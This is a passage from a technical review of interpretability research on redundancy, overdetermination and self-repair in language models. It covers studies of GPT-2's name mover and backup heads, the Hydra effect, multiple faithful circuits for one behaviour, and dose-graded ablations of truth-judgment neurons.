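Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the noising and denoising effects of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of Mary and John sentences. The corrupted sentence in each pair had the same structure but new names, none of them repeated. For some heads, the two effects were very different. In the table, L9H9 means head 9 of layer 9.

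| Head | Role | Margin gained by denoising | Margin lost by noising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9H9 | Name mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | 2.281 |
| L9H6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | 1.558 |
| L10H0 | Name mover | 0.821 | 0.378 | 0.443 |
| L5H5 | Induction head | 0.020 | 1.082 | −1.062 |
| L10H7 | Opposes the right name | −1.614 | −1.249 | −0.365 |

The last column shows the interaction between the head and the rest of the model, with the sign convention used for removals throughout. A positive value means that the head overlaps with another part of the model, and a negative value usually means that it depends on another part. Vaidyanathan and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so their signs are reversed.

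L9H9 has the largest denoising effect of any head. The corrupted sentence uses other names, so the margin between "Mary" and "John" should start near zero, and denoising L9H9 alone restores most of the normal margin. But noising L9H9 reduces the margin by only 0.294, which ranks it 12th by noising. L9H6 ranks 2nd by denoising but 142nd by noising, because noising it increases the margin. A search that noised one head at a time would therefore miss L9H6, one of the circuit's three main name movers, which is the kind of error Mueller warned about.

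A large positive interaction can arise without a second sufficient cause, and therefore without overdetermination. L10H7 normally reduces the right name's margin, so ablating it alone raises the margin by 1.25. After Vaidyanathan and colleagues had ablated the three name movers, ablating L10H7 lowered the margin by 0.27. The interaction between L10H7 and the name movers is therefore about 1.52. L10H7 stops opposing the right name when the name movers are ablated, which offsets part of the loss, but it was never a cause of the right answer in the intact model.

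The known backup heads also account for little of the overlap. L9H9's interactions with the eight heads that Wang and colleagues labelled as backups add up to only 0.32, out of 2.281. Some of the eight do act as backups for the three name movers as a group. L10H2's effect, for example, rises from 0.05 to 0.31 when all three are removed. But L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0, three of the four heads that most resemble name movers, have almost the same effect whether or not the name movers are present. Each has a larger effect when denoised than when noised, so each overlaps with something, but apparently not with the name movers.

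The S-inhibition heads depend on information from the heads that detect the repeated name. All 36 pairs between these two groups had negative interactions, from −0.004 to −0.503.

Across the whole circuit, these dependencies outweigh the overlap. The 26 single noising effects that Vaidyanathan and colleagues report add up to about 5.66, while ablating all 26 heads together lowers the margin by 4.75. Comparing only these totals gives a negative interaction, which might lead someone to rule out redundancy, even though two of the main name movers are among the clearest candidates for it. Group totals are therefore not evidence against overdetermination unless they are broken down.

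The choice of corrupted sentence also affects how much interaction an experiment finds. When only a noun changed from singular to plural, noising and denoising ranked the heads of GPT-2 small almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For the Mary and John task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted sentence swapped the two names and 0.509 when it used new, unrepeated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with new names was 0.15. A report that contributions are additive is therefore weak evidence if it relies on nearly identical sentence pairs.

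Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a more straightforward overlap between two MLP layers of GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a date with a later year. They measured the average logit of the correct endings minus that of the incorrect ones. Ablating MLP1 lowered this difference by 0.374, ablating MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, and ablating both lowered it by 1.107. The joint effect therefore exceeds the sum of the separate effects by 0.216 ± 0.013, and this interaction was similar when they used a different replacement for the ablated outputs.

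Single ablations therefore understate the combined importance of MLP1 and MLP2 in a trained language model, as redundancy would predict. But the overlap is partial, since the interaction is about 20% of the joint effect, compared with 96% for the two neurons that feed σ(8s − 4). Ablating MLP1 alone produces 34% of the joint effect and ablating MLP2 alone produces 47%, both far above the 5% limit used earlier to illustrate a small change. MLP2 also receives MLP1's output, so it may have become more important only after MLP1 was ablated.

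### Ten components behind overconfident answers

The largest departure from additivity comes from a study of why models express high confidence in wrong answers. In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) had two models answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99. They measured the average logit of a set of high ratings minus that of a set of low ratings. The clean prompt contained the model's own wrong answer, and the corrupted prompt replaced it with the right answer. They studied cases where this substitution sharply lowered the model's confidence.

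They then took the ten components with the highest attribution scores and replaced their activations at the last token with those from the corrupted prompt. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, on the PopQA question set, nine of the ten were MLP layers and one was an attention head. The ten individual effects added up to about 20.3, but replacing all ten together lowered the measure by only 8.5.

The interaction terms therefore add up to about −11.8, which again has the wrong sign for overdetermination. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the components share pathways and do not act as independent channels. This fits the components' arrangement, since most are MLP layers that follow one another closely. Replacing an early layer changes the input to later ones, so the sum can count the same loss several times.

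A ceiling would also limit the joint effect, because replacing every component at every position with its corrupted value would only reproduce the corrupted run. In two of the paper's checks on this model and these questions, the two prompts differed by averages of 8.50 and 7.07. The ten replacements together produced about as large a change as the corrupted prompt, so their joint effect could hardly have come much closer to 20.3.

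As in the Mary and John circuit, a negative total could still hide a redundant pair. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, several early MLP layers had high attribution scores but no effect when Zhao and colleagues ablated them singly. Zhao and colleagues treat these layers as relays that do not drive the overconfidence. Redundant causes would give the same result, as would layers whose output at the last token hardly differs between the two prompts, which is plausible because the prompts end in the same words. Ablating only these layers, as a group, would help distinguish redundant causes from layers that contribute nothing.

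Removing more connections at once gives better evidence against a hidden alternative cause. Zhao and colleagues removed the 3,000 highest-scoring connections, less than 0.6% of the total. This eliminated 74% to 79% of the measured overconfidence in the four combinations of model and dataset they tested. If other parts of the model had been enough to produce the overconfidence, most of it should have survived. The test covers only alternatives outside the removed set, because two redundant causes inside it would have disappeared together.

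### How close these cases come to overdetermination

No group in this section passes the five-part test. The causes must all be active in the clean run, each must be sufficient alone and individually dispensable, and together they must be necessary. The results must also stay the same when the surviving causes are frozen.

| Group | Sufficient alone? | Effect of removing one | Effect of removing all |
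|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve neurons, capital questions | No | Its own share of the margin | Margin falls by 27% |
| Disjoint subsets of neurons, original answer | Not tested | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| Name movers in GPT-2 small | L9H9 nearly is | Small for L9H9 | Other heads make up part of the loss |
| MLP1 and MLP2 in GPT-2 small | Not tested | 34% or 47% of the joint effect | Measure falls by 1.107 |
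| Ten overconfidence components | Not tested | Single effects add up to 20.3 | Measure falls by 8.5 |

The mechanisms for factual recall would fail the criterion in the first column, since most of them were insufficient alone. For several of the other groups, the main gap is evidence of sufficiency, because researchers removed components from a working model but seldom checked whether one member of the group could produce the behaviour with the others disabled. They also didn't freeze the surviving components, so none of these experiments can distinguish an overdetermining cause from a backup.

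Head L9H9 comes closest to simultaneous overdetermination. It is active in the clean run and strong enough to supply most of the margin, yet removing it barely reduces the model's performance. Removing L9H9 while holding every later head at its clean output would be the decisive experiment.

With the later heads frozen, removing L9H9 would probably reduce the margin sharply, by roughly the amount the head contributes, because name movers write directly into the residual stream. If so, its small effect in ordinary noising comes from later heads that change their output when L9H9 is noised, rather than from heads whose original output was already enough.

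## Several sufficient circuits for one behaviour

Most of the experiments so far removed parts of a working model without checking whether any of those parts could produce the behaviour alone. Faithfulness tests do check this, because they ablate everything outside the circuit. If two separate circuits pass, each is sufficient in at least this sense, and the pair is a candidate for simultaneous overdetermination.

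### Two paths to one output

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. An input X is either 0 or 1. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X, and the output is Y = A OR B. Y therefore always equals X, and either path alone would be enough.

To find a circuit, a researcher chooses which nodes to keep and sets the others to 0. Keeping only A gives Y = A = X, which matches the full network. Keeping only B or keeping both also gives Y = X. Keeping neither gives Y = 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. Three of the four possible circuits are therefore perfectly faithful.

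Preferring the smallest circuit makes the problem worse, because it rules out the circuit with both nodes, the only one that describes the whole network. It also leaves a tie between the other two. Swapping A and B leaves the network unchanged, so only a preference that treats them differently from the start can break the tie.

Interventions on single nodes do settle the question. Each circuit predicts the effect of forcing A or B to a certain value, and a circuit that omits a node predicts that forcing that node will have no effect.

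| Intervention | Y in the full network | Prediction of circuit A | Prediction of circuit B | Prediction of the circuit with both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | X | X | X | X |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | X | 1 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | X | 1 | 1 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0 | X | X |
| B set to 0 | X | X | 0 | X |

Only the circuit with both nodes is right in every row. The proof in *The Dead Salmons* uses the rows that force a node to 1, but the last two rows, which are ordinary ablations, also help distinguish the circuits. If A were the whole circuit, setting it to 0 would make the answer disappear. Doing so changes nothing in the full network, so A is not the whole circuit.

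Like the removals in the earlier examples, these interventions do not let us distinguish overdetermination from preemption. If we rewire B as an idle backup that copies X only when A is 0, every entry in the table stays the same. Circuit B is still perfectly faithful even though B does nothing in the normal run.

*The Dead Salmons* adds that the example is easy because we know in advance which interventions separate the paths. Finding those interventions is hard in a large network, where two paths may be redundant in some contexts and not in others.

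### Every circuit in a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for the same ambiguity in networks that had learned their task. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute the XOR of two inputs. The network was small enough that they could list every possible circuit and run each one as a separate network.

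One study found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. The researchers then looked for logic gates that matched each neuron's activations and so might describe what it computes. On average, each circuit had about 536 complete interpretations, for a total of 45,543.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with an algorithm for XOR and searching for neurons that might carry out its steps. Neurons counted as a match only if they responded to interventions exactly as the algorithm's steps would. With only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. So although interventions settle the two-path example, more than one explanation can pass an intervention test.

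The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. It fell when one network had to learn several logic gates at once, at least up to four. Language models are far larger than these networks but also have to learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which trend would dominate. Méloux and colleagues concede that their results may not carry over to language models, but they think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should explain why.

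They did try one larger network, which distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The search of the XOR network listed every circuit, so the variety it found does not come from an arbitrary choice during the search. But the 85 circuits are not 85 independent causes, because two circuits that differ by a single connection count separately. Different interpretations of one circuit also all describe the same neurons. Overdetermination requires circuits distinct enough that one would keep working if the other were lost.

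### Two circuits for the Mary and John task

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for such circuits in GPT-2. They used DiscoGP, which learns which connections between components to keep so that a small set can do the task with everything else set to zero. The method also rewards completeness, meaning that the rest of the model should fail at the task once the circuit is removed. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

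On the Mary and John task, this produced two circuits with perfect accuracy, one with 1,158 connections and the other with 1,289, of which they share 96. Chen, Jin and colleagues measure overlap as the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, which here is 96/2,351, or 4.1%.

Call the smaller circuit A and the larger one B.

The two circuits share about twice as many connections as expected by chance, even though the search penalised sharing. GPT-2 has about 32,500 such connections, so two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. Chen, Jin and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance. Results for eight other tasks, mostly tests of grammar, were similar. The overlap ranged from 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

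Unlike the disjoint neuron subsets that changed "Scar" to "Simba", these circuits each produce the model's original answer. In that respect they resemble the two rocks, but removing either circuit from the model left it no better than guessing. It chose the right name only 46.2% of the time without circuit A and 45.8% without circuit B. Yet removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 connections in place. If B were enough to produce the answer in the working model, the answer should have survived.

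The pair therefore fails the third condition of the five-part test, that removing any one cause barely changes the effect. The search makes this outcome likely because it rewards completeness. A circuit would score badly if another circuit elsewhere in the model could produce the behaviour without it, so the search tends to exclude the cases that Mueller described.

Simple addition can explain how two circuits, A and B, are each sufficient alone and necessary in the full model. Suppose each adds 3 to the margin and everything else subtracts 4.

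| What remains | Margin | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Whole model | 3 + 3 − 4 = 2 | Right |
| Only A | 3 | Right |
| Only B | 3 | Right |
| Everything except A | 3 − 4 = −1 | Wrong |
| Everything except B | 3 − 4 = −1 | Wrong |

Each circuit may work alone because running it alone also removes the parts of the model that oppose the answer. In the whole model, those parts are active, and it takes both circuits to produce the answer. Another possibility is that both circuits depend on the 96 connections they share.

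Opposition on this scale is plausible. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that the heads outside the known circuit favour the wrong name once that circuit is disabled. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) found that, across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token typically total seven times the net contribution in its favour.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also offer a proof that different circuits with the same behaviour must exist. They treat each connection's effect as fixed, so a circuit's effect is the sum of its connections' effects. If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, at least two circuits must have nearly the same sum. With enough circuits, two that have nearly the same sum will also have little overlap.

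The proof counts each attention head and MLP layer as one unit, so GPT-2 small has 156 units and at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Each margin that two circuits must match at least doubles the number of possible results, so the proof no longer guarantees a matching pair once they must match on 156 margins. It shows only that two circuits agree with each other, and their agreement with the full model is a separate assumption. If every effect is a fixed amount, the margin contains no redundancy, and only the answer could be overdetermined.

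### Three connections that keep coming back

Chen, Jin and colleagues repeated the search 20 times for each task. On the Mary and John task, the circuits had an average of 929 connections, and only 11 connections appeared in all 20 circuits. They take this as evidence that the circuits have no common core.

But 20 random sets of that size would almost certainly have no connection in common, and these 11 are enough to produce the right name more than 90% of the time with everything else set to zero. Chen, Jin and colleagues then tested every subset of the 11 and found three connections that reach 86.7% alone. When they deleted these three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%, so the circuits rely on the same few connections even though they overlap little.

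The three connections form a chain from the input to the first MLP layer, then to head L10H7, then to the output. L10H7's role is surprising because the head normally lowers the right name's score. It probably helps the right name here because the circuit cuts off the inputs that determine where it attends, so it attends equally to every earlier word. Wang and colleagues found that this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. In a sentence that mentions John twice and Mary once, it would lower the score of "John" more, leaving "Mary" ahead.

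If so, the smallest circuit solves the task by a mechanism that works against the answer in the intact model. So a circuit can be sufficient in isolation without being a cause of the behaviour it reproduces.

Chen, Jin and colleagues also removed these connections from the otherwise intact model. Removing any one left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The connections form a chain, so they cannot substitute for each other, even though this pattern resembles redundancy. Removing one connection breaks the chain, so the model evidently works without the chain. The damage from removing a second must come from other paths that use the same connections.

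They conclude that no single connection is indispensable. When they banned all three connections from the search, they found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full task. They succeeded after splitting the task by name order, with one search using only sentences like "Mary and John ... John gave a drink to" and the other using only sentences that mention John first.

But splitting the task also makes it easier. In the first group, the answer is always the first name, so a circuit that copied the first name would always be right. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* similarly found that differently worded prompts tend to activate different circuits, but using different circuits for different sentences is not overdetermination.

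### How much variety comes from the method

Methods other than DiscoGP also find different circuits for the same behaviour. ACDC tests the heads in each layer in numerical order, which is arbitrary, and Chen, Jin and colleagues got different circuits when they changed that order, as we would expect if the model contained OR gates. EAP is deterministic, but it returned different circuits when they changed only the names in the sentences.

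The value used for ablation also matters. When ACDC replaced activations with those from another prompt, 174 connections appeared in every run, about half of an average circuit. When it used zeros, the circuits were six times as large and the shared connections made up only 14% of an average one. Zeros put the model in a state it never reaches on real text, and the main results in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* all depend on zero ablation.

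The definition of success also affects how much the circuits overlap. EdgePruning circuits that had to match the model's full set of predictions shared 45% of their connections across runs, but only 11% when they just had to get the task right. More circuits can rank the right name above the wrong one than can reproduce all of the model's predictions.

Other work also suggests this. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports that small changes to the data or settings produce very different circuits for the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that the hand-built circuit for this task recovers 87% of the model's logit difference when researchers ablate whole components, but nearly 150% when they ablate connections.

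In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in what they do. They used five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and a copying task. In the task, a sequence such as A B C D appears in the input, A B C appears again later, and the model has to produce D. They sorted the tokens into four bands by how common they were in the training data and added a mixed control condition. Running ACDC three times for each condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

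The circuits for different bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found for only one band also helped with the others, and a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Internal activations were also interchangeable when swapped between bands. Repeated searches on the same band returned different circuits, so much of the variety came from the search.

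A negative result like this is only convincing if the tests could have detected a real difference. To check this, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. Direct ablation confirmed that the rules used different components in six of these models, and their method detected the difference in those six. On the copying task, the method could reliably detect an advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for a circuit on its own band, depending on the model.

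The shared core is evidence against several independent mechanisms for copying, but a connection in it could still have a redundant counterpart outside it. If ACDC tests two interchangeable connections in the same order each time, it will always keep the same one, and the core will not show that the other could replace it.

### Different connections through the same components

Makou and colleagues also found that accuracy was up to 85 percentage points higher when they kept every outgoing connection from each component in a circuit than when they kept only the connections that the search had selected.

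In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, pairs of circuits overlapped much more in their components than in their connections. An attention head sends the same output along all its outgoing connections, so two circuits can have no connection in common and still depend on the same head. Counting such circuits as two causes is legitimate, like counting the eastern and western halves of Schaffer's rock separately, but it does not show that the model has a spare mechanism.

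In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared circuits made of whole components with circuits made of individual MLP neurons. They studied six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Two methods for scoring components gave circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, where 1 would mean identical circuits. For neurons, the overlap was 0.16. Circuits that one of the methods found for two different tasks had a higher average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

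They then tested whether the circuits were necessary by zeroing each one and, for comparison, a random set of the same size and composition from outside it. The component circuits were clearly more important than the random sets for five of the six tasks, all except Boolean logic. Using average activations instead of zeros did not change their conclusions.

If two circuits for a task were fully redundant, removing one should do little harm. The damage in five tasks is therefore evidence against a complete second mechanism outside each circuit. It is weaker evidence on whether the two methods' circuits are redundant with each other, because removing one also removes a good part of the other. Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.23 share more than a third of their components.

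The damage was also fairly general across tasks. With one method, removing a task's own component circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. Most of the shared components were MLP layers, which may be necessary for almost anything the model does. Neuron circuits were more task-specific, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next.

The weak effect on Boolean logic could come from redundancy, or from scoring methods that picked components that don't matter. Telling these apart would require checking whether the circuit can do the task alone.

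### Small sets for a single prediction

Oskin did test sufficiency, on one prediction at a time and with much smaller components, each a single MLP neuron or one channel of an attention head. In a model with the architecture of GPT-2 small, eight components were enough to produce the predicted token when Oskin zeroed all the others at the position where the model made the prediction. Eight randomly chosen components never produced the token in 115 predictions. In twelve models from other developers, with up to 7 billion parameters, the number needed ranged from two to sixteen.

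The random sets show that the search found components with a real effect. But Oskin zeroed the other components at only one position, so the intact model still processed the earlier text, and the eight components could use the results through attention. They are sufficient for the last step of the prediction, given that earlier processing.

Changing the answer required removing thirteen components. If no smaller set would have changed it, then removing the eight sufficient components would leave the answer intact, as overdetermination requires. But the same numbers could arise if each component contributed an additive share and the margin was large enough. Removing the eight, searching the remaining components for a second sufficient set, and measuring the margin each time would help distinguish the two explanations.

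### Which explanations remain

Several of these studies address one alternative to overdetermination, but none of the studies of language models addresses them all.

| Study | Search method | Ablation values | Shared parts | Idle backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-path example | Excluded by design | Excluded by design | Excluded by design | Excluded by design |
| Méloux and colleagues | Excluded by listing every circuit | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |
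| Chen, Jin and colleagues | Affects the circuits found | Affects the circuits found | Many shared components | Not excluded |
| Makou and colleagues | Explains much of the variety | Not excluded | Shared core found | Not excluded |
| Li and Subramani | Affects the circuits found | Conclusions hold with averages | Partial overlap | Not excluded |
| Oskin | Random sets fail | Not excluded | Not excluded | Not excluded |

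The last column shows the most serious gap. Chen, Jin and colleagues argue that their circuits are not backups because they are already active when the model runs normally. Their main test cannot show this because it sets the rest of the model to zero, which is the condition that would switch a backup on. To show it, they would need to freeze circuit B at its ordinary activations before disabling circuit A.

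## Backup components and self-repair

When a researcher ablates part of a language model, later parts often change their output in ways that partly compensate for the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it is the best-documented form of redundancy in language models. They have observed it in the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama and Chinchilla families, on narrow tasks and on ordinary text.

Self-repair usually counts as preemption, because the later components contribute more only after someone removes the earlier one. But according to a 2026 study, many of the components that seem to compensate were working against the answer all along.

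### Name movers and their backups

GPT-2 small has three name mover heads, L9H6, L9H9 and L10H0, which copy the right name to the output in the Mary and John task. Wang and colleagues found them with path patching, which changes the signal a component sends along chosen routes. They replaced one head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names. They held every other head at its original output and let only the MLPs and the normalisation respond. Doing this to any of the three heads sharply lowered the margin.

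They then ablated all three name movers at once and let activations in the rest of the model change in response. The margin fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38.

Together, these results come close to the freezing experiment that would settle whether L9H9 is an overdetermining cause. Removing L9H9 lowers the margin substantially when the other heads are frozen, but removing all three name movers lowers it very little when the other heads can change. The other heads' original outputs were therefore not enough to maintain the margin. This means L9H9 fails the fifth condition for simultaneous overdetermination, that the results hold when the surviving causes are frozen, if the effect is the margin. The question is still open if the effect is the answer, because the margin can fall a long way and still favour "Mary".

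Wang and colleagues repeated the path patching with the name movers removed to see which heads had compensated. They labelled eight heads as backups, using an arbitrary cut-off of a 2% effect on the margin and excluding heads that already belonged to another group. Four of the eight behave much like name movers, two attend equally to both names and copy both, and the other two mainly attend to the repeated name.

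Wang and colleagues report that the backup heads that contributed most after the ablation had already been helping slightly before it. Part of the recovery also came from the two negative name movers, L10H7 and L11H10, which lowered the right name's logit less once the name movers were ablated.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether their circuit had missed any true duplicates. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, then compared the two margins. The margins stayed close when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a greedy search found sets whose removal left the margins up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the normal margin. The circuit must therefore omit something that matters, but this test does not show whether the missing parts are backups, duplicates or something else.

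They doubted that training would produce perfectly redundant modules, though they thought redundancy was more likely on a narrow slice of the training data. They guessed that the backups came from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and so rewards the network for working without them.

### The Hydra effect

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) reports self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout. Dropout therefore can't be the general explanation for self-repair, though it could still have encouraged the backups in GPT-2.

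They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance in two ways. Direct logit attribution gave the layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's preferred token. To measure its total effect, they replaced the layer's activations with activations from 15 other prompts, let everything after it respond, and recorded how much that logit changed.

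For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the direct effect. It should have been at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers.

In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more, while the other attention layers hardly changed. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They also found that late MLP layers, which often lower the score of the preferred token, lowered it less after an ablation. For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. If a layer contributed 2 to the logit, for instance, ablating it would lower the logit by only about 0.6.

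Compensation was most predictable after ablations of attention layer 23 of 32, where it explained 92% of the variance in the later changes. Almost all of the response there came from MLP layers suppressing the token less, so little of the study's most regular case of self-repair came from a backup taking over.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why an ablation cannot separate these two responses. The output is y = x + f, where x normally equals the input u, and f is a later component that responds to x. Suppose u is 3:

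| Later component | Output in the intact run | Output after setting x to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Erases x, so f = −x | 3 − 3 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Backs up x, so f = 0 unless x changes | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 3 = 3 |

Setting x to 0 doesn't change the output with either a backup or erasure. In the first case, the output stays at 3 because the backup now supplies it. In the second, x never affected the output, because f always cancelled x.

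It is unclear why a model would become robust to ablations, since they never happen in normal use. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that training sometimes breaks components, which would favor robustness much as dropout does, but they did not test this.

### Suppression and normalisation

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall et al., 2023) explains part of the recovery in GPT-2 small more specifically. It shows that L10H7 lowers the score of whichever token the model currently predicts most strongly. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly, so L10H7 suppresses it less. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) describes this as a partial explanation of the backup behaviour.

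Rushing and Nanda then looked for self-repair on ordinary text. They ablated single attention heads in several models, using up to a million tokens of training text per model, and defined self-repair as

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the right token's logit and ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found some self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. They concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

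Some self-repair occurred even when no attention head or MLP came after the ablated head, which left only the final normalisation to explain it. If S is the divisor before the ablation and S′ the divisor after it, then

change in the logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and the ablation shrinks the divisor so that S/S′ is 1.02. The logit changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21, so a 2% rescaling offsets more than half of the 0.5 loss. The same rescaling would add only about 0.07 to a margin of 3.56, because the margin is much smaller than the logit. Some of the self-repair measured on single logits would therefore be smaller if researchers measured the margin instead.

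Rushing and Nanda tested one head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it contributed most. The normalisation divisor shrank on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with activations from other text, on 99% when they used averages and on all of them when they used zeros. Across many layers and models, they estimate that normalisation offsets about 30% of a head's direct effect. Elsewhere they give about 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a smaller amount when repair is incomplete. They treat the figure as a rough indication. This effect comes from rescaling everything that remains, so it is not redundancy between components.

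Another part of the recovery came from individual neurons that had been opposing the ablated head. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3, and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7.

Like L10H7 and the name movers, this pair has a positive interaction although only one side supports the token.

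When one late head in Llama-7B was ablated, the single neuron in the final MLP layer that compensated most, out of 11,008, made up for at least 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. Which neurons compensated depended on the text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest compensators on more than 16% of the tokens that Rushing and Nanda examined. These figures describe neurons selected for how much they compensated, and many other neurons changed in ways that partly cancelled out.

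### Evidence for real backups

Some heads do seem to take over a task, so reduced opposition does not explain all self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that GPT-2's backup heads sometimes copy names on ordinary text, with nothing ablated. The heads also began to copy names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read.

Rushing and Nanda suggest that several heads respond to the same signal, which indicates that the text calls for a name. The first head to respond supplies the name and removes the signal, so later heads do nothing. If a researcher ablates the first head, the signal remains and a later head responds. This would be the same kind of preemption as when the second assassin holds his fire because he sees the first one shoot.

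Swapping residual streams gives imperfect evidence for this mechanism, because it has the same effect as deleting every layer between the name movers and the backups. Any of those layers might have been suppressing the backups. Rushing and Nanda call the wider hypothesis speculative, and they note that induction heads and previous token heads don't seem to undergo self-repair.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

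Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that earlier studies could not have distinguished a backup component from one that responds in proportion to its input. An ordinary ablation compares one altered state with the intact run. If a component contributes more after the ablation, it might have switched on at some threshold, or its contribution might grow steadily with the strength of the ablation. Distinguishing the two requires testing ablations of intermediate strength.

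Four models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. The analysis used only the pairs that a model judged correctly, between 478 and 598 per model, and measured the margin between the right verdict and the wrong one.

In each model, one or two neurons carried about 53% to 57% of this margin. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If a core neuron has the activation a on a statement and a′ on its partner, let m be the midpoint between them and Δ = a′ − a. They set the neuron to

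m − (λ/2)Δ

where λ is the dose. At a dose of 1 the neuron has its normal activation, and at −1 it has the activation from the partner statement. At 0 it sits at the midpoint and carries no information about which of the two statements the model is reading.

They then examined 81 directions later in the four models. A direction here is a fixed pattern that the model can add to the residual stream, such as the output of one neuron. All of them promote or suppress words related to truth or falsehood. To measure a direction's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with the one it has on the partner statement, whose core they had dosed in the opposite way, and recorded how far the margin fell. A positive contribution supports the right verdict. Their proposed law is

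E(λ) = own + γλ

where E(λ) is the direction's contribution. The constant "own" is what it contributes when the core is neutral, using information from elsewhere in the model. The slope γ is how strongly its contribution depends on the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a relay if γ is positive and a counterweight if γ is negative.

Consider a component with own = 0.5 and γ = −1.5:

| Dose | State of the core | Contribution to the margin |
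|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | 0.5 − 1.5 = −1.0 |
| 0 | Neutral | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 |
| −1 | Value from the partner statement | 0.5 + 1.5 = 2.0 |

In the intact run, this component lowers the margin by 1. If a researcher ablates the core by making it neutral, the component raises the margin by 0.5 instead, even though neither own nor γ has changed. The measured self-repair is therefore 1.5, of which 1.0 is opposition that has stopped and 0.5 is support that was already present but hidden by the larger opposing term.

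A dormant backup, by contrast, would contribute nothing at a dose of 1 and perhaps nothing at ½, then start to contribute once the core's signal fell low enough. The component in the table is already at −0.25 at a dose of ½.

The four real counterweights that Ahmad and colleagues use as illustrations, one for each model, give even less support than this example. All have a negative value of own, so they still oppose the right verdict when the core is neutral. In Qwen, the neuron has an own of about −1.8 and a slope of −1.16. Under the law, its contribution is about −2.9 in the intact run, −1.8 with a neutral core and −0.6 with the core fully reversed. It supports the right verdict only when the core goes well past the value it has on the partner statement.

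### How strong is the evidence for the law?

Of the 81 directions, 68 had a slope that differed reliably from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Six of the other 13 came close to passing this test. The test shows only that a direction's contribution changes with the dose, so the response may not be linear.

To test the shape, Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variance in the new measurements, depending on the model, and typically missed by about 9% of a direction's range. These fits allow a separate value of own for true and false statements. With a single shared value, the lines for Mistral predicted worse than a simple average.

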